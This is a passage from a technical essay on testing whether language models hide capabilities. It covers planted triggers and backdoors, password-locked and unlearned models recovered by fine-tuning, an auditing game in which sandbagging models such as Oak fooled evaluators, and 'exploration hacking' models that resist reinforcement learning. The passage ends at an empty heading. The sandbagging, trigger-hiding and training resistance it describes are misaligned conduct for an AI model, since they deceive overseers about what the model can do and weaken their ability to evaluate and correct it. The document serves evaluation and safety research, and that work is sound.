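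Other planted behaviours vary in how closely a prompt must match the trigger. Any mention of pi was often enough to trigger the behaviour in Jane Street's warm-up model, but putting "Solve this:" before the board stopped the Game of Life behaviour.

Part of the difference may come from the training examples. If they contain only the full trigger and unrelated text, training does not penalise the model for responding to half the trigger. Adding near misses paired with normal answers means the model has to learn the exact phrase.

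### From logic formulas to networks

An evaluator with the weights may be able to read the trigger phrase from them instead of guessing combinations, as Khilar did with "ledger", because the weights must encode the phrase somehow. A method that could do this for any network would solve the problem of narrow triggers.

Such a method probably can't be efficient. In 2017, Katz and colleagues studied networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that deciding whether such a network has an input that gives its output a chosen property is NP-complete.

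A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every one. Searching for a triggering input is similar, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed input.

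NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method, and most researchers believe P and NP are different.

The proof that input search is NP-complete turns logic formulas into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula like this one:

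(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or *c*)

Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not *a*" is 1 − *a*. If the three terms in a clause have the values *x*, *y* and *z*, one ReLU unit is enough to evaluate it:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y* − *z*)

This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. For a formula with *k* clauses, a final unit combines the results:

output = ReLU(sum of the clauses − (*k* − 1))

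The output is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, setting *a* and *b* to 1 and *c* to 0 makes the first clause 1 and the second 0, so the output is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Changing *b* to 0 makes both clauses 1, and the output becomes ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

Finding an input that makes the network output 1 is therefore the same as solving the formula. In a text version, each variable could be a position in the prompt that holds either "yes" or "no". A network that accepts any number as input needs extra units to rule out values between 0 and 1, because setting every variable to 0.5 would otherwise satisfy every clause.

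This network has the same problem as the lock, since its output is 0 whether an input violates one clause or many. An evaluator could count the satisfied clauses instead, which gives credit for partial solutions. But the search might then stop at a local minimum that satisfies all but one clause.

### The refuted hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't say how long the hardest cases take. Researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for that. It said that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some constant above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic then published its own refutation. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, the main factor in the new method's running time is

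2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>

where the *O* hides a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, but only slightly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, a formula with a million variables has an exponent of about 970,000.

The refutation therefore makes little difference to prompt search. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method will never beat the 3-SAT solvers people already use. The method also doesn't improve on what was known for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network into a formula similarly adds variables for the values computed inside the network.

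The proof that input search is NP-complete does not depend on the hypothesis, and P versus NP is still open. Fortnow believes P and NP are different but doesn't expect to live to see a proof, whether by a person or a machine.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

The networks in the NP-completeness proof are built to encode formulas. Planted triggers raise the separate question of whether someone who alters a model can hide the change from someone who can read the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game played with functions that output yes or no.

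1. The attacker chooses a class member *f*, such as a decision tree of limited size, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, *x*\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the same class, *f*\*, which gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger but agrees with *f* on all but a small fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

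The defender sees a full description of the function. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins almost every time, even when the attacker knows it.

The defender only has to recognise the trigger, which is easier than finding it. A defender who could reliably find the trigger from *f*\* could win by checking whether the input they received matches it. So if no efficient strategy wins, no efficient search can reliably find the trigger.

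The reverse is not true. A counterexample is the class of functions that, like combination locks, accept exactly one three-token combination. The attacker chooses one of these functions, a combination is drawn uniformly at random, and the attacker must replace the function with one that accepts that combination. The defender can test the function on the combination. If the function accepts it, the combination is almost certainly the trigger, because an ordinary function in this class would accept a random combination only once in 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> tries. But someone who had to find the combination by trial and error might need 4,000 years.

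Picking the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen *f* matters because an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with a lock that the trigger opens and replace it with one that the trigger doesn't open. The defender would then always receive an ordinary lock and a combination that fails to open it, and could only guess.

### Why defending is related to learning

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends mostly on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If it is 3, for example, there is some set of three inputs for which all eight patterns are possible. The locks have a VC dimension of 1, because no lock opens for two combinations.

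Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × *ε*))

where VC is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million, the defender loses about one game in 1,000, give or take that factor. If the attacker can change one answer in 1,000, the defender may do little better than a coin toss.

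The defender collects the function's outputs on a sample of random inputs, uses them to predict what the output should be on the input it received, and compares the prediction with the function's actual output. A mismatch suggests that the input is the trigger. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no changed outputs. Because a sample may still contain one, the defender repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

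A more flexible class needs larger samples, which are more likely to include a changed answer. The attacker can exploit this flexibility by using a set of inputs for which the class allows every pattern of answers. Changing the answer on the trigger then produces another ordinary member of the class, and the original answer can't be inferred from the answers on the other inputs.

The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs to predict a function's answers accurately. This link between learning and defence partly holds when computing time is limited, because any class that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. But some classes are easier to defend than to learn. Christiano and colleagues found that decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly random inputs can be defended in no more time than it takes to run one tree.

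Circuits, which are networks of logic gates, are much harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient strategy can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The result extends to neural networks because ReLU units can act as logic gates, as they do in the 3-SAT example, so an efficient defence that worked for every neural network would also work for these circuits. A defender with unlimited time could still win if the attacker changed few enough answers, so the difficulty comes from the computation rather than a lack of information.

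*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove under similar assumptions that even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently uncover certain behaviours planted in particular kinds of network.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

Recent work has tested some of the assumptions behind these theorems. The results of Bogdanov and colleagues, and one of those of Goldwasser and colleagues, assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) cannot be solved efficiently. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. None of the theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

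CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic had found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream cryptography based on unstructured lattices. It also mentions slightly faster classical attacks that follow from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these too affect structured lattices. The theorems about planted behaviours use general lattice problems, so the assumption that those problems are hard still seems sound.

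Another result by Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutual friends that someone has hidden in a random network. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that finding cliques takes exponential time in the worst case, but that argument no longer holds. Fortnow points out, however, that a false hypothesis can still have true consequences. The planted-clique assumption is also weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis in one respect, since it only rules out polynomial-time methods.

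The theorem on circuits is more open to doubt because it assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues say that researchers believe this is possible under well-founded assumptions, though it is far from practical.

The best-known constructions rely partly on elliptic curves, which also protect much of the internet. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography but did not name the algorithms. If the weaknesses extend to the elliptic curves used for obfuscation, those constructions might fail. The theorem would still be correct, but we would have less reason to believe its assumption.

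### Planted behaviours and ordinary skills

Even if every assumption holds, we can infer little from the theorems about a capability that a model picked up in ordinary training. NP-completeness is a worst-case property, and many individual cases are easy. For example, random 3-SAT formulas with about as many clauses as variables are usually quick to solve. Fortnow notes that even if P and NP are different, 3-SAT solvers and neural networks might work well on the problems people care about. Known-answer tests are therefore a better guide than the theorems to whether a search works on a particular model.

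The theorems about planted behaviours assume that someone has built or altered the model to hide something. Ordinary training isn't meant to hide anything, so many different prompts should elicit a skill like translating French.

Ordinary training can still produce narrow triggers, especially for memorised text. A model might recite a serial number only after the exact words that came before it in the training data. Image generators that repeat a memorised picture are a similar case. A general skill is less likely than a memorised item to depend on one prompt.

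An evaluator can allow for both ordinary and locked capabilities when interpreting a search that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model lacks the capability, a 49% chance that it has it in an ordinary form, and a 1% chance that someone has locked it behind an exact phrase. Suppose also that the search finds ordinary capabilities 90% of the time and never finds locked ones. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 50% to about 11%, and the locked case accounts for about a sixth of that 11%. If the search instead finds ordinary capabilities 99% of the time, the probability falls to about 3%, and the locked case accounts for about two thirds of it.

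## Checking a failed search by changing the model's weights

If no search finds a prompt that makes a model translate French, an evaluator with access to the weights can try fine-tuning the model. Suppose a few training steps on 50 French words and their translations are enough to make it translate thousands of other French words. The model can't have learned the other translations from those 50, so they must already have been stored in its weights, and the searches probably missed a way to elicit them.

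Fine-tuning avoids several of the problems with prompt search. Weights, unlike tokens, can change in small steps. The evaluator also doesn't need to find an exact trigger phrase, because training can make the model use the skill without it.

Successful fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the skill in the strict sense, since there may still be no prompt that elicits it. But if a few training steps are enough to make the model show the skill, it is hard to be confident that no such prompt exists.

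### Biology knowledge that came back

Che and colleagues made this comparison on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with the aim of removing biology knowledge that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions from each of eight such "unlearning" methods and added one that other researchers had released. They measured the remaining knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 0.25.

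Five of the attacks changed only the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, one that built its prompt from the model's word probabilities, one that had a second language model write the prompt, and one that used a prompt written by hand. Six more changed the model's activations or weights. Two of these optimised vectors at the embeddings or at an early layer, one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least, and three fine-tuned the model, two on biology papers and one on unrelated text from Wikipedia.

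The table gives the scores for the most successful version from each unlearning method.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
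| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Representation rerouting trains a model so that its activations on the unwanted subject point in unrelated directions. It cut the score from 0.70 to 0.26, and the best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 0.28. An evaluator who ran only those five attacks might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on activations or weights raised the score to 0.66, recovering about 90% of the loss.

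Fine-tuning on biology was usually the strongest attack. It did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also ran a private prompt attack, which fine-tuning matched or beat on 60 models. A fine-tuned score is therefore a useful estimate of the most that prompting could achieve, but it isn't a guaranteed ceiling, because the private attack did better on the other five models.

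The main exception to the quick recovery was TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised the TAR model's score by more than ten percentage points. However, TAR had badly damaged the model, which scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original. When a model struggles to write fluently, it is hard to tell whether its knowledge of biology is hidden or destroyed.

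The prompt searches were also short. Che and colleagues list 10 to 50 backward passes for GCG, which needs one per step, so the searches ran for at most a tenth of GCG's original 500 steps. A better search might have found more. The gradient search in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* succeeded on a similar model, which suggests that prompts can elicit much of this knowledge.

Across the 65 models, the correlations between the gains from different prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so when one attack failed on a model, the others usually failed too. Five failed prompt searches are therefore much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than five independent failures would be.

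Attacks on activations also tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks, so they can help predict whether a model is vulnerable to an untried prompt attack. The link was weaker for the institute's private attack, where only deleting weights and training on unrelated text still clearly correlated with success.

### Unlocking models with a password

With unlearned models, nobody knows in advance how much a prompt could recover. Password-locked models remove this uncertainty, because the password is a prompt that recovers the hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was missing, then fine-tuned these locked models without using the password.

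For programming and mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on one type of math problem recovered as much performance on the other types as training on a mixture did. On the multiple-choice test, the recovery spread less evenly across subjects.

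Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, which made many mistakes, the locked models became better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. An evaluator who saw the score level off might have mistaken that score for the model's limit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

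Even good demonstrations may not be enough if the model can't imitate them. On a task of explaining bugs in code, training on reference explanations left a large performance gap, while training on explanations from the unlocked strong model closed it.

Password locks may be easier to undo than natural obstacles, because researchers usually add them to a finished model with a little fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch, with the lock in place, to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, though the total was still small.

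In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ways of eliciting capabilities from password-locked models. Fine-tuning worked best, putting worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and steering the model's activations was ineffective. Steering vectors recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning in Sinii and colleagues' mathematics experiments, so a method's success on one kind of problem may not carry over to another.

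### An auditing game

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators who didn't know. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, and another had to identify which of them were underperforming. Two models, Cedar and Oak, had password locks. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages mid-argument.

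Cedar underperformed on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model. Oak did so only on computer-security puzzles, and its "password" was a formatting detail. Oak performed at its full ability if the list of available tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. A prompt search would be unlikely to include that change unless somebody already suspected it.

In the first phase, the evaluators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting misled them because some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even when the prompt was irrelevant text such as Bible verses.

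In the second phase, which lasted 80 person-hours, the evaluators could fine-tune the models. For each task they tried, they trained the model on one correct demonstration from a version of Claude Opus. Cedar improved so much that they identified it, and they also stopped suspecting one of the honest models. But they ran out of time to train Oak on the security puzzles and wrongly cleared it. They finished with two correct out of five.

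After the game, Taylor and colleagues ran the missing test and found that one demonstration raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by about 35 percentage points. One demonstration of the right task was therefore enough to restore both underperforming models.

However, training sometimes improved honest models too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the evaluators remained suspicious of it. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same replies and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. The evaluators also kept the stage of training with the best test score, which tends to exaggerate improvement.

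These false alarms matter less for measuring what a model can do than for detecting whether it is underperforming on purpose. If an honest model gains 10 points on new questions from one example, its earlier score underestimated its ability. The noughts and crosses result may not show greater ability, because a model that copied a winning sequence might lose to any other opponent.

Training on a different task didn't reliably restore performance. Training on one science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the security puzzles by 17 points, but training on other tasks barely changed Oak's. The evaluators had tried this on Oak during the game, and the lack of improvement helped persuade them that Oak was honest. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't restore either model's performance.

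### Whether the training taught the skill

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it lacked. A model trained on an entire French dictionary would translate well whether or not it knew any French before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The demonstration might have taught Oak something about the puzzles, or the password might not have brought out everything Oak could already do.

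The most direct way to tell whether training taught a model facts or elicited ones it already knew is to train it on some facts and test it on others that can't be guessed from them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this with models that had gone through unlearning. Training on the first set of facts recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on the second. The training data didn't contain those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

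This test works well for separate facts, such as the meanings of French words. It is less decisive for a general method, because a model could learn a cipher from 50 messages and then correctly decode a new one. For such skills, the amount of information the model needs is a better guide.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. They record the model's loss on each example just before training on it, then subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. Adding up the differences gives

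excess description length = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (loss on example *i* before training on it − final test loss)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 8 bits per message on the cipher and finish at 1 bit after 100 examples. The first could already decode the cipher and only had to learn that the task called for it, so its loss falls to 1 bit after one example, and its excess is 8 − 1 = 7 bits. The second has to learn the cipher itself. Its loss stays at 8 bits for the first 50 examples and then falls to 1 bit, so its excess is 50 × 7 = 350 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn 50 times as much information.

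One example can have a large effect because it can determine which of its existing skills a model uses. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could have the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single demonstration shows the model which kind of answer the user wants without teaching it arithmetic.

They report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, found that a few bits from one example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already has the knowledge.

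The number of weights that have to change is also evidence of whether the model already had the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of a performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, which is far too little to store a French dictionary.

A quick improvement can still mislead if the model is only learning the answer format, as probably happened in some of the mathematics experiments with steering vectors. Even a model that was guessing would then improve, because more of its lucky guesses would be marked correct. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

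### Models that never had the knowledge

The best comparison is with a model that never had the skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about the same kind of biology from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When they later tried to teach these models the missing subject, the models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

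By contrast, Che and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 50 steps, and no run used more than about 400,000 tokens. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. That step used 64 short passages from biology papers chosen to leave out the hazardous material, so it can't have taught the model much of what the test covered. The two studies used different models and training settings, but the amounts of text they used differ by a factor of more than 700.

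Training on unrelated text separates the two cases even more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed by a form of representation rerouting quickly recovered it, while models that had never seen the biology didn't improve. General articles contain little of this knowledge, so the first model must have kept it.

The same study shows how an attack on activations can give a false positive. Optimised vectors raised the scores of the models without the biology when the questions listed the possible answers, but not when the models had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the vectors taught general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Such tricks can be effective, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. Che and colleagues also optimised their activation attacks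 on multiple-choice questions, so some of their gains may have the same cause. Their fine-tuning used papers instead of questions, which makes that explanation less likely for the largest recoveries.

Controls like these let an evaluator estimate how likely it is that the model has the skill. Suppose the probability is 33% after a failed prompt search, and that brief fine-tuning produces a high score 90% of the time if the skill is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. A high score then raises the probability to 82%, and a low one cuts it to 5%. If the same training could teach the skill to half of the models that lack it, a high score would raise the probability only to 47%.

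### When fine-tuning fails too

Failing to restore a skill by fine-tuning is usually stronger evidence that the model lacks it than a failed prompt search is, but the model may still have the skill. Fine-tuning may fail because the evaluator has no good demonstrations, especially if the model is better at the task than any person who could write them. For open-ended work such as research, it may not be clear what a perfect demonstration would look like. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from another model could disrupt how a reasoning model normally works through a problem.

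Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it needs some early successes. In one method, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming, where the locked model sometimes succeeded. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at it, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens.

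Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. The choice of algorithm also mattered. Greenblatt and colleagues struggled to get PPO, a widely used method, to work at all, so an evaluator who tried only PPO might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill.

A model could also avoid the successes that training would reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in this way. The models resisted reinforcement learning on the chosen tasks but still did well on related ones.

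Slow recovery is similarly ambiguous. It usually suggests that a model never had the knowledge, but it could also mean that the model was trained with a method such as TAR, which aims to make fine-tuning itself harder. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can build in this resistance during a model's original training, by using text on a subject to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject later.

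An evaluator can give the training method a known-answer test too, by locking a copy of the model so that it translates Spanish only after a password and checking whether fine-tuning restores the skill. If fine-tuning doesn't restore Spanish, its failure to bring out French is little evidence that the model can't translate French. If it does restore Spanish, that doesn't prove it would also bring out French, because an artificial lock may be easier to break than whatever is hiding the French.

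## How much of the input space a search has covered

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that a search missed, but it gives little information about which untried prompts would have worked. After any search, nearly all prompts remain untried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a standard GCG run tests 256,000 of the 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token prompts, or about one in 4 × 10<sup>94</sup>, and a thousand such runs would test about one in 4 × 10<sup>91</sup>.

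A search's chance of finding a capability depends on more than these fractions. Suppose a model translates French whenever the prompt contains the token "translate". About 0.02% of 20-token prompts contain it, so 256,000 random prompts would include about 51 that work. If the model instead needs two particular tokens next to each other in the right order, the same number of random prompts would cover the same fraction of the space but have only a 0.05% chance of including one that works.

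Coverage would be more informative if evaluators could group prompts that have the same effect and test one from each group, but there is no accepted measure of which prompts act alike. Similar wording is a poor guide, since changing a list's indentation unlocked Oak in the auditing game. Prompts with very different wording can also have much the same effect, as with AutoPrompt's gibberish and the handwritten prompt for film reviews. Comparing activations may not help either, because a small difference could separate a right answer from a wrong one.

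An evaluator can claim that they checked every input in some set, that no input in some region can elicit the capability, or that inputs drawn from a stated distribution rarely elicit it. Each of these claims is more specific than a percentage of the input space.

### Trying every input in a set

A one-token input is the easiest to cover, because an evaluator can try the whole vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* does this with ten open reward models of 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model rated every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 ratings for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma 2. On the smallest model, the best answers included "LOVE" and "felicity", and the top score was about 4.6, which no single token can beat on that question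 because the search covered them all.

The result doesn't extend to longer answers. On the same model and question, a version of GCG found "** LIFE.", which scored 9.4, about twice the score of the best single token. At 1,000 ratings per second, rating every pair of tokens would take about two years, and every triple more than 500,000 years. The ranking also depends on the question. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings scored higher.

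An evaluator can still check longer prompts exhaustively by choosing a smaller set. For example, 30 instructions, 40 layouts and 25 choices of worked examples make 30,000 prompts. Testing them all would show whether any of them makes the model translate French. The test would also cover the kind of detail that unlocked Oak, such as two-space indentation, but only if the evaluator thought to include it in one of the layouts.

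*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies the same approach to formal proof. It verifies a circuit (a part of a network that carries out one task) at the scale of GPT-2. The calculation uses exact fractions, so rounding errors can't affect the result, but it still checks a finite list of prompts one at a time.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that only runs the model and looks at its outputs may have to try every input to prove something about all of them. Any untested prompt could be the exception. To rule out inputs without trying them, an evaluator has to use the model's internal calculations.

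### Proving that no input in a region works

To prove that no input vector in some region makes the model answer "dog", an evaluator can bound the margin, which is the model's score for "dog" minus its highest score for any other token. If the margin is below zero throughout the region, no input there makes "dog" the top answer.

The simplest method works out the range of possible values at each layer from the ranges at the layer before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example that shows how these ranges become too wide. Two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates

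*y*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>

so both results lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. The sum is 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a method that keeps only the two ranges has to allow for *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> both reaching 2 at once, which can't happen, so it gives a range of −4 to 4.

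The error can grow exponentially with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a tighter method with a version that used simple ranges for part of the calculation, on networks that recognise handwritten digits. With two layers, the bounds were nearly identical. With four layers they differed by about 4 to 6, and with six layers by about 750 to 790. If a margin never rises above −5 but the method can only prove it is below 745, the proof fails.

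Tighter methods write each bound as a formula in the original inputs. In the example, they would keep the expression 2*x*<sub>1</sub> and get the exact range. They still have to approximate any nonlinear step. For a ReLU unit whose input *x* lies between −1 and 1, the usual upper bound is the line (*x* + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 when *x* is 0, but the unit outputs 0 there. Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that verifiers put linear bounds on these products too.

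Bounds that are too loose make the result inconclusive, but they don't lead to false proofs. The verifier can divide the region into smaller pieces and try again on each, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially, as the worst-case hardness of the problem suggests.

The largest language models that researchers have verified in this way are small by current standards. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from input to output, which they believe nobody had reported before at that size. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), they studied only which token a part of the model attends to most. They proved that small changes to the input couldn't alter this in 41% of cases, and in 91% of cases a search found no small change that did. The true share of cases where no small change can alter it is therefore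 between 41% and 91%. Each example took about 45 minutes.

The regions in these proofs are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues let every number in the input vectors change by up to 0.001 or 0.002, which they estimate is 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. Although such a region contains infinitely many vectors, the only prompt in it is the one they started from, so the proof doesn't cover any other prompt.

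Even within those regions, the results for deeper layers rely partly on a sample-based estimate of the error, which Zhang and colleagues enlarged by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in the 450 cases they checked, but this does not prove that none exist.

A proof that covers many prompts may need a set of prompts with a simple description. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends sets that follow a formal pattern, because a proof can then deal with the pattern instead of each prompt. But an evaluator looking for unexpected wording can't easily describe it with a pattern in advance.

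### How rare a behaviour must be

When a proof isn't possible, an evaluator can still put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs. Let *p* be the probability that an input drawn at random from some distribution produces the behaviour. If *n* inputs drawn independently from that distribution all fail to produce it, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 3/*r* on the chance that a restart succeeds, after *r* restarts have failed.

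| Random inputs without the behaviour | Upper limit on *p* | Events this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that people send deployed models billions of queries a day. At that scale, a behavior could occur thousands of times a day even if a million test samples were clean. Testing 3 billion inputs at 1,000 per second would take 35 days.

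The limit applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from, so the evaluator has to state that distribution. *ProCerDCL* (2026), for example, gives probabilistic guarantees for text classifiers, including BERT. Its distribution keeps the length of a text fixed and gives each token the same chance of changing into one of its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The guarantee therefore covers small random substitutions but not a complete rewording.

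Sampling tokens uniformly at random would be a particularly bad choice for the French task. Suppose that about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each position in ordinary text. Only 10<sup>60</sup> of the 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token prompts would then be ordinary text, or one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Even if a model translated French after every ordinary prompt, a billion random strings would almost certainly include none of them.

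A low rate also doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, since one reasonable prompt that works is enough to show the model has it, however rarely people use that prompt. The rule of three is more useful for estimating how often a behaviour will appear in ordinary use.

### Why an optimiser's candidates are not a random sample

An evaluator can't validly apply the rule of three to GCG's 256,000 failed candidates to conclude that fewer than about 12 prompts in a million work. The rule requires independent inputs from a known distribution, and GCG's candidates meet neither condition. Each candidate differs by one token from the current prompt, so a run of 500 steps tests 500 tight clusters of prompts, and each cluster is built around a prompt from the one before.

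The candidates can also leave out common prompts. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever the last token is one of 1,000 punctuation marks and symbols, which is true of 1% of all prompts. A random sample of 256,000 prompts would include about 2,560 that trigger the behaviour. If GCG starts with a word in the last position and the gradient never shortlists any of those symbols, the search will test none of the prompts that work. Its failure therefore doesn't put an upper limit on how many such prompts exist.

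A search can also be biased in the other direction. If its gradients are good, it may find a prompt that random sampling would almost never reach. This is why people use such searches, but such a success doesn't show how common working prompts are.

### Correcting for a biased search

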